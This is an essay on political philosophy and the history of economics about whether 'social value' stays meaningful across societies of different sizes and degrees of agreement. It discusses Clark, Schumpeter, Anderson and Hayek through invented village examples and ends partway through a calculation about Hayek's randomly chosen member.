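# Whether social value means anything across societies of different sizes, or only where members share values

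## What is meant by social value, and what the question asks

Social value is the worth of a thing, an act or an institution to a society as a whole. People appeal to it when they say that nursing contributes more to society than advertising does, or that a town library is worth what it costs, as do governments when they choose between a bypass and a hospital wing. Economists argued over the idea in the early twentieth century, and political philosophers still argue about whether a large society, whose members follow different religions and want different things, has any common standard for such judgements.

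In a village where everyone knows everyone and wants much the same things, "the baker is worth a lot to us" seems to state a fact. In a nation, it is less clear who "us" is or whose standards apply. Perhaps the term "social value" keeps its meaning only where people already agree on what is worth having. Or perhaps it means the same thing everywhere, and social value is only harder to work out in a large society. Much of the confusion comes from treating a large society and a divided one as the same.

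Suppose a village of 150 people and a nation of 50 million each have a midwife, a storyteller and a shrine. What is each of the three worth to the village, and what is it worth to the nation? The midwife delivers babies and occasionally keeps a mother from bleeding to death. Almost nobody wants to die in childbirth, whatever else they believe, so this is the easy case for anyone who thinks social value still means something when the size of a society changes. The storyteller tells old stories, in a language and with jokes that mean little to outsiders. Some people pray at the shrine and would give up a lot to keep it, while others find the worship offensive and want the shrine gone. People can disagree this way in the village as easily as in the nation.

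### Three uses of the phrase

Writers use "social value" for at least three things, and only worth to a society is at issue here.

*The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's guidance for officials who assess public spending, defines the social value of a proposal as its value to UK residents. Officials must consider prosperity, justice, security, health and the environment, along with how the gains fall among different groups, for the whole population and not just for taxpayers or the government itself. An earlier edition, in a passage that Prospect quotes, treated "net value to society" and "the social value" as the same thing, which is also ordinary usage. The definition covers nearly seventy million people who agree on fairly little, and officials can apply it without first establishing that those people share values. This shows how officials use the term, but it doesn't prove that their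 usage makes sense. The definition also sets the boundary of "society" by residence, and choosing a different boundary would give different answers.

Psychologists and sociologists mostly mean what Steinert (2023), in *Psychology and Value*, calls values in the plural, the goals and ideals that people consider important, as distinct from value in the singular, a quality of some object. The psychologist Milton Rokeach took values to be lasting beliefs that one way of acting, or one state of existence, is preferable to its opposite. He thought that everybody has the same 36 values and that people differ only in how they rank them. Shalom Schwartz, whose theory is now among the most widely used, describes values as desirable goals that guide a person across many situations. According to Gaskell (2011), in *The role of plurality and context in social values*, research on "social values" in this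 tradition concerns people's ideas, stated or unstated, of the right social order for a good life. Gaskell complains that researchers often use the term interchangeably with "attitudes". In an older sociological usage, W. I. Thomas and Florian Znaniecki, whose definition appears in *The Concept "Social Forces" In American Sociology*, applied "social value" to anything that members of a group can encounter and that has a meaning for them. The shrine is a social value by that definition, both for the people who pray there and for those who want to demolish it.

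Shared values are the standards by which most members of a society judge what is good or important. A researcher can learn from a survey that most villagers prize hospitality without learning what the midwife is worth to them.

The use of "social value" to mean market price comes from economics. In the 1880s the American economist John Bates Clark held that market value is society's measure of usefulness, with society considered as one great isolated being. *The "Social Value" Debate* (Fiorito, 2024) traces what followed. Clark knew that price doesn't always match effort, and observed that an hour of an eminent lawyer's work might sell for as much as a month of a seamstress's. His son, John Maurice Clark, complained in 1915 that economists were confusing two meanings of the phrase, one that varies independently of prices and one that they deduced from prices. He still wanted a workable concept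 of social value, because without one there is no standard for judging reforms that overrule the market.

That purpose requires social value to be distinct from price, and the storyteller example shows why the distinction is useful. An evening of stories may earn a supper in the village, while the same stories, recorded and sold across the nation, may earn a fortune. The difference in earnings reflects the number of listeners and what they can pay, which leaves open whether the nation is better off by that amount.

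### What it would mean for the concept to apply

Suppose someone says that the concept of social value does not apply to a nation of 50 million. This could mean any of four things:

1. The words have no definite sense. Nobody has explained what it would be for "the midwife is valuable to the nation" to be true.
2. The words have a sense, but there is no fact of the matter. We understand the claim, and nothing settles it either way.
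3. The members of the nation do not agree about it.
4. Nobody can measure it.

The economist Joseph Schumpeter made a complaint of the first sort in *On the Concept of Social Value* (1909). He argued that the concept has "no obvious or natural meaning" outside a communistic society, where the community consciously asserts its wants and directs production to meet them. He accepted the phrase as shorthand for the many ways in which individuals affect one another, but denied that it named anything further. The economist and philosopher Friedrich Hayek later made the same sort of complaint when he denied that services have a "value to society", as opposed to value for particular people.

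A claim can be intelligible and still be neither true nor false. Everyone understands "The shrine is worth more to the nation than the storyteller," but if nothing determines how much entertainment is worth as much as a given amount of devotion, then nothing makes the claim true or false.

Disagreement is a different problem, and often a less serious one. In Vienna in the 1840s, the physician Ignaz Semmelweis had doctors disinfect their hands before attending births. Many of his colleagues rejected his explanation of why this worked, but the practice saved mothers' lives while they argued. That dispute was about means, since both sides wanted the mothers to live. The dispute over the shrine is about ends, so it is harder to say that one side simply has its facts wrong. Philosophers are divided largely over whether disagreement about ends means there is no fact about social value, or only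 makes that fact harder to see. Unanimity doesn't guarantee a fact either, since everyone in a village can believe that its shrine brings rain and be mistaken.

The UK government tells officials to express costs and benefits in pounds where they can, and to take account of the rest by describing them in words or other quantities. Ranking options by monetary return is only a first step, so something can have value for these purposes without having a price. A calculation can also produce a number that doesn't measure any value. Suppose a pollster asks all 50 million people to rate the shrine from zero to ten, and half answer zero and half answer ten. The average is five, but nobody gave that rating, and it may not measure the shrine's value to any person or group.

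These failures are mostly independent, with one exception: if the phrase "social value" has no meaning, there is no fact about social value and nothing to measure. Showing only that people disagree, or that nobody can produce a figure, does not show that the phrase is meaningless.

### Size and agreement

In some small societies, members share most of their values, and in others they are divided over them. The same is true of large societies.

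| | Members largely agree | Members are divided |
|---|---|---|
| **Small** | A Hutterite colony | Antelope, Oregon, in the early 1980s |
| **Large** | Egypt | Germany |

Hutterites are Anabaptist Christians who trace their beginnings to Moravia in 1528. Members own nothing privately, and their colony provides for them from birth to death. Colonies have historically had between 75 and 150 members, according to Anabaptist World's *Census documents growth of Hutterite population, colonies*, and South Dakota News Watch reports that a colony splits off a daughter colony when it gets too big. These colonies are about as close as North America comes to the village in the argument. Even so, one of the three main Hutterite groups divided in 1992, so shared faith and property do not rule out a serious quarrel.

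Antelope was a ranching town of some forty people when followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh began to settle nearby and then in the town. They won control of the council and renamed the town Rajneesh. The longtime residents and the newcomers were few enough to know one another by sight, but they agreed on almost nothing about how to live.

The two large cases come from research by the economists Klaus Desmet, Ignacio Ortuño-Ortín and Romain Wacziarg, who used answers to the World Values Survey, an international survey of norms and attitudes. *Diverse countries, diverse cultures* (2017), the American Economic Association's short account of their work, describes Egypt as having many ethnic groups and a relatively uniform culture, and Germany as having little ethnic diversity and a variety of cultures. "Agree" is a matter of degree here, since Egyptians give more similar answers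 than Germans do but are still far from the unity of a colony. "Divided" means divided over what is good or important. Differences of descent or language are a poor guide to such division, as these two countries show.

People who ask whether social value still means anything in larger societies usually compare something like the Hutterite colony with something like Germany. Germany has both more people and less agreement about values, so if the term seems to mean less there, we can't tell whether size or disagreement is the reason. The other two cases, Egypt and Antelope, are more informative. If the concept depends on shared values, it should fit Egypt better than Antelope, even though Egypt has something like a million times as many people.

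### Pluralism, incommensurability and comparison

Value pluralism, the thesis that there are several basic values that do not reduce to one, is easy to confuse with disagreement about values. Monists reject pluralism. They include utilitarians who hold that friendship and knowledge matter only because they add to happiness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism*, the dispute is about how many values there are, not whether rival value systems exist, and it does not settle whether values are objective. Berger (2015), in *Genuine Value Pluralism and the Foundations of Liberalism*, likewise treats pluralism as a claim about the nature of values, not about the variety of people's beliefs. The members of a Hutterite colony could therefore all be pluralists who agree that piety and health both matter and that neither is a form of the other, while a nation of convinced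 utilitarians might never agree about what makes people happy.

One argument for pluralism starts from regret. Suppose the village has timber for only one roof and puts it on the midwife's house instead of the shrine. Even if that choice is right, the villagers may reasonably regret leaving the shrine without a roof. The philosophers Michael Stocker and Bernard Williams thought such regret is hard to explain if only one thing matters and the village got more of it by choosing the house.

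Two values are incommensurable when they have no common unit of measurement. Some philosophers reserve the word for values that nobody can rank, which is a stronger condition because ranking does not need a unit. J. B. Clark drew a comparison with light, where the eye can judge two lights equal but cannot tell how much brighter one is than another.

An interpersonal comparison is a judgement that one person's gain is larger or smaller than another's. Any total for a society seems to need such judgements, and they are difficult even where everyone has the same values. The economist Charles Pearson argued in 1913, in a footnote that Fiorito reproduces, that even if A and B each judge their own cost and gain to balance, this gives no common unit unless A's gain truly equals B's and A's cost equals B's. The problem arises with only two people, so even a village has it.

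Some also worry that people with differing values cannot sustain a society at all. The political theorist William Galston thinks that pluralism supports a presumption in favour of individual liberty, and has asked how a viable political community could then be secure. Arneson (2009), in *Value Pluralism Does Not Support Liberalism*, denies that pluralism supports any such presumption. But he allows that Galston may instead be asking whether a decently ordered public life would become impossible if most people came to believe that they ought to be free to live by their own values. Arneson says this is an empirical question that philosophical arguments cannot answer. It is also a different question from the one about social value, since a nation might hold together without any common ranking of the shrine and the storyteller, and a village might break up over the shrine even though every household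 in it still needed the midwife.

### Two answers

On one view, value is always value for some purpose, so calling something valuable to a society means placing it in that society's ranking of purposes by importance. A community with a common way of life has such a ranking, and its members can say truly what the midwife, the storyteller and the shrine are worth to it. A nation of people who pursue their own purposes has no shared ranking, so nothing can be valuable to the nation as a whole. A midwife there is worth a great deal to the women she attends and to the people who love them, but the nation is not a further party to whom she has value.

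The rival view is that a society is the people in it, and a thing has value to the society when it makes their lives better on the whole. Some needs are common to human beings. Mothers need to survive childbirth, for example, whether they live in a village or a nation and whatever their neighbours believe. A larger or more varied population makes the assessment longer and parts of it doubtful, but it is still an assessment of whether people's lives go better.

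Both views allow "social value" a meaning in a Hutterite colony. They differ on Germany, and just as sharply on Antelope, which had very few people. Neither view makes size decisive. The first view, that the phrase has meaning only where members share values, gives reason to doubt its meaning in large societies only if people share fewer values as their numbers grow, and that claim needs its own evidence.

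## Whether society as a whole can value anything: Clark and Schumpeter

John Bates Clark thought that a society itself values things, much as a person does, and that market prices record the results. If he was right, "social value" would have a meaning even in a large society whose members disagreed. A man with conflicting wishes can still decide what a coat is worth to him, and a nation of 50 million could likewise decide what a midwife's work is worth to it. From the 1880s to the 1910s, economists, most of them American, argued over whether a society can value things in this way.

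### Society as a single buyer

Clark began with one person's judgement. In "The Theory of Value", a chapter of *The Philosophy of Wealth* (1886), he separated a thing's absolute utility, which is all the good it does, from its effective utility, which is how much worse off its owner would be without it under present circumstances. The air in a house keeps people alive, but if some of it vanished, more would flow in, so that particular air has no effective utility. A glass of water has a little, because someone would have to refill it. Clark defined value as the measure of effective utility.

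Clark thought society makes the same calculation. If a loaf disappeared, society would lose only the small amount of labour needed to replace it. So a poor man's last loaf can have immeasurable value to him but little to society, and it sells for no more than a loaf that a rich man would hardly miss. Clark held that society ought to feel the suffering of every member, and he cited poor laws and almshouses as signs that it did. But he treated who bears a loss as a question of fairness within society, separate from the size of the loss.

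Clark worked out the measurement in *The Distribution of Wealth* (1899), using the example of a man who lives alone and makes everything he uses. The man spends his first hour of work on food, the next hours on lesser necessities and comforts, and the last on some small luxury. He stops when another hour would bring him more weariness than pleasure. If his bread spoils, he bakes again and goes without the luxury. Losing the bread therefore deprives him only of the luxury, which he had judged just worth an hour of tired work. The same is true of anything else he can make in an hour.

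Clark then sorted the goods of a whole society into five groups, from necessities down to luxuries. If society lost any of the first four, it would use its last hour of labour to replace that group and give up the fifth. Bread matters more than jewellery in absolute terms, but each group has the same effective utility. The unit of value is the sacrifice that everyone together makes in the final hour of the working day. He chose labour as the measure because he thought people can tell when a pain offsets a pleasure, though not when one pleasure is twice another. If a man would walk one mile for the first pleasure and two for the second, the miles give the ratio between the pleasures. Fiorito points out that Clark never explained why the pain of work should be easier to measure than pleasure.

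Moving from the man to the society raises a worse difficulty. The man who loses his bread gives up his own luxury to replace it, so he will certainly make the exchange. In a society, the hungry person and the person with the jewellery are usually different people, and nothing guarantees that the second will give up anything for the first. Benjamin Anderson asked in *Social Value* (1911) whether all are fed before any begin to enjoy luxuries. If they aren't, the ranking from necessities to luxuries doesn't describe what the society does with its labour.

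Clark also measured the value of each particular product, using the labour that it leads everybody else to do in return. If a weaver's year of work leads society to work two minutes in return, and a carpenter's year leads it to work three, the weaver is two-thirds as efficient as the carpenter. By this measure a popular singer is worth a great many seamstresses, partly because her listeners have money.

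Edwin Seligman, Clark's friend and colleague at Columbia University, tried to explain how society arrives at its estimates. In 1901 he wrote that an apple is worth twice as much as a nut only because the community, after comparing and averaging individual preferences, finds the unsatisfied desire for an apple twice as keen. When he reused the passage in his 1905 textbook, he replaced the averaging with an assumed "marginal individual" whose pleasure and sacrifice exactly balance. Critics replied that nobody had shown such a person to exist. Seligman had also argued that an opera singer is worth more to society than a street-sweeper because replacing her would take more effort. In the textbook he replaced the singer with a skilled factory hand, presumably because effort can train a factory hand but can't supply a great voice. Frank Taussig of Harvard thought the whole theory amounted to one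 familiar fact, that the demands of many people with different tastes and purchasing power affect a thing's price.

### Schumpeter's reply

Schumpeter's article of 1909 was a friendlier attack than its conclusions suggest, and he thanked Clark in a footnote for revising the manuscript. He said that the question was purely one of method and had nothing to do with whether socialism or private property was better. But he also thought that the theory had large practical consequences. If competitive prices measure worth to society, then under free competition everyone who supplies labour, land or capital receives what the contribution is worth to the community, and there is little to complain of. Schumpeter denied this, and his argument runs as follows:

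1. Only individuals feel wants. A society has no brain or nerves. People do want things for others, or for the whole country, as when they want battleships, but it is still individuals who want them.
2. What a good is worth to a person depends on how much of it that person already has, and on his or her means in general. Nobody values bread by the quantity of it in the country.
3. Prices result from individuals using their own means to satisfy their wants.
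4. So prices depend on how wealth is distributed. The same goods and the same wants would give different prices if the wealth were in other hands.
5. A community that valued things for itself would not be bound by that distribution. Market prices are therefore not the values that it would set.

The argument depends most on its fourth step, which can be illustrated with two imaginary villages. Each village has ten households, 1,000 kilograms of grain in total, which people use as money, and one oven, which bakes eight loaves on baking day. All twenty households need bread equally and have the same tastes. Each will pay up to 1% of its grain for a first loaf, up to 0.5% for a second, and nothing for a third. The baker charges the highest price at which every loaf sells. In the equal village, each household has 100 kilograms of grain. In the unequal village, two households have 300 kilograms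 each and the other eight have 50 each.

| | Equal village | Unequal village |
|---|---|---|
| Most that a household will pay for a first loaf | 1 kg | 3 kg (rich), 0.5 kg (poor) |
| Most that it will pay for a second | 0.5 kg | 1.5 kg (rich), 0.25 kg (poor) |
| Price when the oven makes eight loaves | 1 kg | 0.5 kg |
| Households without bread | 2 | 4 |
| Price when the oven makes four loaves | 1 kg | 1.5 kg |
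| Households without bread | 6 | 8 |

On an ordinary day, with eight loaves, the two rich households buy two each, and the baker can sell the remaining four only at a price that poor households will pay. Bread costs half as much as in the equal village, even though twice as many households go without it. On a bad day, with four loaves, the rich households buy all of them, and bread costs more than in the equal village. If the price measured what a loaf is worth to the village, the unequal village would value bread less than the equal village on an ordinary day and more on a bad one, but the two villages have the same need for bread on both days.

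The example also illustrates Schumpeter's point that we can't tell from the price whether the weakest buyer, who would drop out if the price rose at all, is the poorest or merely the least keen. In the unequal village, at a price of half a kilogram, the weakest buyers are poor households buying their only loaf. If the equal village baked twelve loaves, its price would also fall to half a kilogram, but its weakest buyers would be households buying a second loaf.

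Prices are misleading in another way, even where wealth is equal, because they follow the worth of the last unit sold, while the whole supply can be worth far more. If a nation has plenty of midwives, one more or one fewer makes little difference and the fee may be low, though together they save thousands of lives. Schumpeter concluded that everyone gets less than their contribution is worth to the community, and that someone whose contribution has enormous total worth might get very little.

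Clark could answer the objection about the distribution of wealth. He acknowledged that loaves would do more good if they were moved from the rich to the poor, but added that wholesale confiscation would be a violent revolution and would ruin everyone. He took the laws of property as conditions that society must respect when it estimates value. On this reading, the price of bread in the unequal village is what a loaf is worth to the village, given who owns the grain. That is consistent, but it concedes most of what Schumpeter wanted. Because the price depends on the village's arrangements, nobody can use it to show that those arrangements are good for the village.

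The villages do not show that social value is meaningless, though. We compared them by counting households without bread, and could sensibly say that the equal village's loaves did more good on an ordinary baking day. That relied on our stipulation that every household needs bread equally. Outside an invented example, somebody has to defend comparing households' needs, and Schumpeter's article does not discuss whether anybody can.

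### What the exception requires

Schumpeter named three conditions under which market values would match the values of a society that decided for itself:

1. The members habitually meet to express their wants, and everyone's wants receive equal account regardless of wealth.
2. The same kinds and amounts of goods are produced as the self-directing society would produce.
3. The goods are distributed on the same principle.

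He thought actual market societies fail the first two, and probably the third, because a community in charge of its own affairs might well distribute by need. Even the village where households have equal wealth falls short, because they never meet to say what they want. If they did, they might give the loaves to the families with small children.

Schumpeter made one exception, for communistic society. He meant a type of economy, not an existing state, since he was writing before the Russian Revolution. The members of such a society could together rank their needs and direct their land and labour accordingly, as an isolated man does.

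A communistic society has no brain or nerves either, and only its members feel its wants. Schumpeter half admits this when he says that someone would have to determine the wants of such a society "somewhat artificially". His premise that only individuals feel wants therefore cannot distinguish it from a market society. The difference must lie in joint decision and joint control, but those come in degrees. When a parliament votes taxes for a battleship, the nation has decided something together and paid for it from common funds. It is hard to see why this isn't a small instance of what Schumpeter allowed in a communistic society, yet he classed the battleship with individual wants.

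The exception does not depend on size. The 2,000 people of a market town might all attend the same church and agree about nearly everything. If they own their shops and fields separately, the price of bread there comes from what each of them can pay, and by Schumpeter's test the town has no social value of bread, however small and like-minded it is. Some equally small places came closer to meeting the test. Anderson mentions that in the medieval English manor, the manor court settled many questions about planting and treating the land by vote, so the community decided at least those questions together. A Hutterite colony comes closer still because it holds property in common.

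The Soviet Union had nearly 290 million people in its last years. The state owned almost all the land and factories, and a central agency, Gosplan, planned what they should produce. The party leadership controlled the plan, and citizens had little say in it. Schumpeter wanted all individuals to act "as a community consciously and jointly", so the Soviet plan is better described as showing what the leaders valued. Dictatorship was the obstacle, and a village headman who owned every field and consulted nobody would fail to meet Schumpeter's condition for the same reason. A large country that voted on its plan might meet it. A larger population would make it harder to decide jointly, perhaps much harder, but Schumpeter gave no reason to think it would be impossible.

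The exception also does not require shared values. People who want different things can meet, weigh each person's wants equally, and settle on a plan that many of them dislike. (Whether any fair rule can turn their differing preferences into one ranking is a separate problem.) Shared tastes are not enough either, since the unequal village shows that identical tastes do not bring prices into line with need. Schumpeter's argument therefore gives little support to the view that social value exists only among people who share values. Hayek later made a different argument, that a large free society has no common scale of ends.

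Schumpeter still thought social value indispensable for studying a communistic economy and "most useful", as a scientific fiction, for some purposes in studying a market economy. An economist can work out how a single community would allocate its labour, then use the result to introduce the harder case of many separate owners, as earlier economists had used Robinson Crusoe. The fiction does harm when someone takes it for a description and infers that competition gives people what they deserve.

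### Anderson's social mind

Anderson, who had studied under Seligman, agreed with the critics on much. He rejected the idea that social value is a sum or an average of individual satisfactions. He also thought that Schumpeter's side explained value in a circle. On their account, bread has value because people want it and have the means to buy it, but those means are themselves things whose value needs explaining.

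To escape the circle, Anderson looked beyond wants and costs to the rest of social life. Law and morality settle who owns what, and whose wants count. A change in inheritance law, or in attitudes to child labour, changes prices even if nobody's appetites change. He argued that all these influences together produce values that belong to no individual. A farmer can't alter the price of wheat by thinking differently about it. To him it is an external fact, like the weather or the law against murder. Anderson called the source of such values the social mind, and he defined a thing's value as its power to move people to act. He did not measure that power by strength of feeling. Americans felt far more strongly about the gold standard during the election campaign of 1896, when it was in dispute, than afterwards, when it was secure and governed their affairs more effectively.

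If Anderson was right, this kind of social value is as real in a large, divided society as in a small, harmonious one. The wheat market was already enormous, and he described prices as the outcome of moral, legal and economic forces that often conflict, as when temperance campaigners oppose drinkers.

He was surely right that law and morality shape prices, and that prices confront each person as something external, but this doesn't show that a social mind exists. A traffic jam is also outside each driver's control, and none of the drivers intended it, but it doesn't take a social mind to produce one. Schumpeter had already accepted that people influence one another's wants through fashion and imitation. In a 1921 comment quoted by Fiorito, the economist Frank Knight accused the social value school of confusing social influences on individual judgements with judgements made by society.

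A second objection is more damaging, and it draws on Anderson's own reply to Schumpeter. Schumpeter had suggested that belief in social value leads to a rosy view of the existing order. Anderson replied that his theory was neutral. The idle heirs of millionaires, he wrote, may spend so freely that they make the services of panders worth more than those of statesmen and inventors. The panders would then have the greater social value in his sense of the term. That may be a sound description of what moves an economy, but people who ask what a midwife is worth to the nation want to know whether the nation is better off for having her, and neither price nor power to move people settles that.

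One of Anderson's observations does bear on Schumpeter's exception. The Austrian economist Friedrich von Wieser had imagined a communistic society without rich or poor, in which need and scarcity alone determined value. Anderson pointed out that such a society was less simple than it seemed, because it would need a rule of equal distribution. Either its members would have to hold moral values that made them keep the rule, or the government would have to work extraordinarily hard to enforce it. So even if a community can in principle make a joint decision without shared values, it may need a fair amount of agreement or force to keep carrying it out.

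### Social value without a social person

Some economists dropped the idea that society itself values things but still used the idea of value to society. Clark's son, John Maurice Clark, asked what a transaction does to everyone it affects, including people outside it. Whiskey has a price because drinkers will pay for it, but it also does harm, and prohibitionists spend time and money fighting it. The price doesn't reflect their effort unless they get a law passed, and then the price may go up.

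George Watkins, in a short book of 1915 that Fiorito describes, noticed that some purchases add little or nothing to a society's welfare. When a man buys a carriage to outshine his neighbours, Watkins thought, their envy roughly cancels his pleasure. A public library or a park adds more because many people can enjoy it at once. Two such goods might therefore sell for the same amount and still differ greatly in how much they benefit a town, even if everyone there is equally rich.

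Watkins insisted that "society as such is not a consumer", and also wrote of society's total utility. The two claims are consistent because the total is a sum of what individuals gain and lose, so society itself doesn't have to enjoy anything. But adding up those gains and losses means weighing one person's pleasure against another's envy, and we can't do that from the carriage's price or its owner's feelings.

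## Hayek's argument that a large society has no common scale of ends

Hayek denied that society has a total utility, which Watkins had treated as a sum of individual gains and losses. He made the case while discussing pay in *The Mirage of Social Justice* (1976), the second volume of his *Law, Legislation and Liberty*. He wrote that arbitrators in wage disputes had searched for nearly a century for principles of a just wage and had found none. Many people still believed that a nurse's work has some definite value to society, and that her wage is unjust if it falls short. Hayek replied that there is "strictly no such thing" as value to society.

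Hayek made one argument about what a free society is and another, a dozen pages later, about what happens to moral duties as a society grows. Only the second depends on the number of members, though readers easily confuse the two.

### Why nothing has value to a free society

The argument about free societies can be set out in six steps:

1. A service has value only to particular people, or to an organisation.
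2. Members of the same society value the same service very differently.
3. The values that different groups place on different services are incommensurable.
4. So a service could have one value to society only if society had a single scale of ends, an ordering of everyone's purposes by importance.
5. Only an organisation has such a scale. The members of a free society pursue their own purposes under general rules.
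6. To make a whole society serve one scale would turn it into an organisation, and that would be totalitarian.

Hayek's main example compares a man who sells matches to millions of people and earns $200,000 a year with a man who gives great wisdom or exquisite pleasure to a few thousand and earns $20,000. The incomes show only that a large group of people together paid the first man more than a small group paid the second. Nobody weighed matches against wisdom on society's behalf, so Hayek thought it was a mistake either to say that the match seller is worth ten times as much to society or to protest that the market has ranked the two men wrongly. He likewise said that a Beethoven sonata has value to those who know and appreciate it but not to society.

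Prices don't supply the missing comparison. Someone who buys both bread and candles will adjust her purchases until the relative value to her of the last loaf and the last candle roughly matches their relative price. But if nobody buys both candles and stories, the ratio between their prices matches nobody's preferences. Hayek made this point with goods that only men use and goods that only women use.

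With the words "or to an organisation", Hayek allowed that things can have value to a firm or a farm. Neither has a mind, any more than a nation does, but someone allocates its means according to a plan. He reserved the word "economy" for arrangements of that kind and coined "catallaxy" for the web of exchanges between them, from a Greek verb that means both to exchange and to turn from an enemy into a friend. So his complaint that people personify society is basically that they credit it with a plan. His allowance for organisations is close to Schumpeter's exception for a community that jointly decides what to produce, but Hayek thought that a whole society organised in that way would have lost its freedom.

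### What changes as a society grows

Hayek traced the demand for social justice to feelings that people developed in small groups. Suppose the midwife in a village of 150 breaks her leg. Her neighbours know that she can't work and has children to feed, and they know what they would lose if she left. They can probably agree on what they owe her. Hayek thought people were likely to form a common view of each member's proper status only where they were familiar with the nature and importance of one another's work.

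In the Great Society, Hayek's name for a large order of strangers linked by exchange and general rules, most of what people produce goes to people they will never meet. A match seller can't tell whether his next box will meet a desperate need or go into a drawer with six others. He cannot aim at fair results for his customers, so the rules that bind him have to apply to kinds of action, for example by forbidding fraud or requiring him to keep contracts. Hayek added that if the law is to treat strangers as it treats neighbours, it can enforce no duty to a neighbour that it would not also enforce to a stranger. The rules must therefore demand less as they cover more people. People may still take on heavier obligations to friends, but only by choice. Hayek regarded this as moral progress, since the stranger had once been an enemy. He also remarked that trade unions, which were loudest in demanding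 social justice at home, were regularly the first to reject the same claims when made for foreigners.

Hayek is right about the limits of knowledge, but he draws his conclusion about duties too quickly. An individual cannot look after 50 million people, but an institution can often find out which of them need help. A hospital's admitting nurse, for example, knows the patients even though the taxpayers who fund the hospital don't. In *The Political Order of a Free People* (1979), the third volume of the same work, Hayek himself calls an assured minimum income a necessary part of the Great Society, because people who have left the small groups they were born into can no longer make claims on those groups. A duty that villagers once owed one another thus persists in a large society, where the government takes it over.

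The argument about growth also doesn't bear directly on whether anything has social value. Even if the law should require less of us towards strangers, it doesn't follow that a stranger's life is worth less to the nation, or that its worth has become meaningless.

### Size, ignorance or freedom

Hayek gives three reasons why the Great Society has no common scale of ends: its size, everyone's ignorance of most of its affairs, and its members' freedom. He sometimes gives all three on the same page, but they have different consequences.

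Large size is neither necessary nor sufficient for a society to lack a common scale of ends. An army of a million has a single scale, and so did the Soviet plan, at least on paper. Hayek feared that a modern state would impose one scale on its citizens, which he could hardly have done if their numbers made this impossible. Antelope was small but had no common scale.

Freedom is compatible with a common scale of ends if people agree on the scale and aren't compelled to serve it. Hutterites accept their colony's way of life through adult baptism, and Hayek had no objection to organisations inside a free society. If a whole nation freely adopted one ordering of ends, it would have a common scale without tyranny. Hayek thought this would not happen, because the larger a society becomes, the fewer particular facts and interests all its members have in common. That may well be right, but it is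 an empirical claim about how people behave.

Hayek thought that a large society depends on a few very abstract shared values but lacks shared ends. He used "ends" for the particular results that people aim at and "values" for kinds of things that they generally regard as desirable. In a Great Society, he wrote, the rules of just conduct are the only values common to all. Strangers can trade because they agree about property and promises, even if one will spend the proceeds on a shrine and the other on a campaign to close it. His argument therefore doesn't support the claim that large societies have no shared values.

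Hayek's remaining argument is that the general welfare cannot be a sum of individual satisfactions because no government can know what the satisfactions are or what they depend on. This is an objection to measuring social value, and a good one against an official who proposes to set everyone's wages by it, but it doesn't show that there is nothing to measure. Some number of people in a nation of 50 million have toothache right now, even though nobody knows what the number is.

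The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friedrich Hayek* attributes a stronger view to him. On this reading, prices are like words, and asking what rice ought to cost before anyone has traded it makes no more sense than asking what sound people ought to make when they mean rice. Even a planner with unlimited computing power could not work out the right price, because the information comes into existence only as buyers and sellers respond to one another. If so, there is no fact about prices to be ignorant of before people trade. But this applies only to facts that trading creates, and whether a mother survived childbirth is not one of them.

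### Whether different values can be added

Even if ignorance is no obstacle in principle, the differences between people might be. Hayek infers from the fact that members of a society value a service differently that it has no value to them collectively. The difference alone proves little. If a storm drops five centimetres of rain on one farm and one centimetre on the next, we can still add up the water that fell on the valley, because both amounts are in the same unit. Hayek's argument therefore depends on his claim that the values are incommensurable.

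Hayek supports that claim with little beyond the failure of money as a common unit. Suppose the match seller has two million customers and the wise man has four thousand. Each customer then pays ten cents a year for matches, and each reader or listener pays five dollars for wisdom. These amounts don't show how much worse off either group would be without the service. Without matches, the customers might have gone without a hot meal, or might have bought a lighter. As Schumpeter had argued, the amounts also depend on who has money. But the failure of money doesn't rule out other common units, such as years of life or some measure of how well people are doing.

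Some comparisons of value do not need a common unit. Suppose that every household in the nation would give up the storyteller before the midwife. We can't compare how strongly different households feel about this, but each values the midwife more, so it seems unreasonable to deny that she is worth more to them all. Nobody has imposed a scale, and the households may agree about nothing else. In this case, Hayek's first three steps can all be true while his conclusion is false.

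Unanimity of that kind is rare among 50 million people, and some hermits and childless lovers of stories will rank the two the other way. To say which is worth more to society when people disagree, we need a rule for weighing one person's preference against another's. Hayek would reasonably ask who chose the rule. But he had claimed that the idea of value to society is confused, and the unanimous case shows that at least some statements about it are clear enough.

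The problem is in his fourth step, where "a single scale" can mean two things. It can be a ranking that members of a society must serve, as soldiers serve a campaign plan, or a ranking that an observer uses to judge how the members are doing. Only the ranking that people must serve threatens their freedom. A demographer who finds that one nation has fewer deaths in childbirth than another, and calls that an improvement, has not ordered anyone to do anything. A government might enforce the demographer's standard harshly, but that would be a reason to limit the government.

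It is also difficult to say how much of a total one person has contributed. Suppose that two fishermen can launch their boat only together and bring home ten fish. Measured by what his absence would lose, each man contributes ten, but there are only ten fish to share, not twenty. In a passage that appears in Uneasy Money's *Wherein Hayek Agrees with DeLong that Just Because You’re Rich* (2017), the economist Brad DeLong argues that we can divide output according to contribution only where returns to scale are constant, so that doubling everything people own and sell exactly doubles the product. He argues that this condition fails in an economy that draws most of its wealth from inherited knowledge and from networks, and that high earners are mostly lucky. This supports Hayek's refusal to treat incomes as rewards for what people have done for society, but not his denial that there is a total,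 since we can still count the fish without knowing how much each man contributed.

Hayek himself wrote of benefits to society. In *The Mirage of Social Justice* he says that new opportunities for exchange are as beneficial "for society as a whole" as the discovery of new resources, although some people lose by them. Three years later he advised governments to time their investment so that it brings "the greatest benefit to society". These phrases might be slips or shorthand. If they are shorthand, they most likely refer to the standard he proposed for judging a large society.

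### The chances of a member picked at random

Hayek thought policy in a free society should aim to improve, as far as possible, any randomly chosen member's chances of achieving his or her own purposes, whatever those are. He compared good rules to a pocket knife, which a walker packs without knowing what it will be for, because experience has shown that knives are useful.

People can agree on such rules while disagreeing about ends. In one of Hayek's examples, several mothers each have a desperately ill child, and there is only one doctor. The mothers will never agree on whose child the doctor should see first. But before anyone is ill, they can all accept that the doctor should visit in some regular order that saves time, because this gives every child a better chance. Agreement is easier because the mothers want the same kind of thing, each for her own child. It would be harder to win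 agreement this way on a rule for deciding whether the shrine stays open, because some of its opponents would find even a 50% chance of its survival offensive.

He distinguished two places where chance enters. A person's position offers a range of opportunities, and there is also the chance of being in that position at all. If a tenth of the nation worships at the shrine and has a 30% chance of living as it wishes, while everyone else has an 80% chance, then a member picked at random has a chance of

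0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 80% = 75%.

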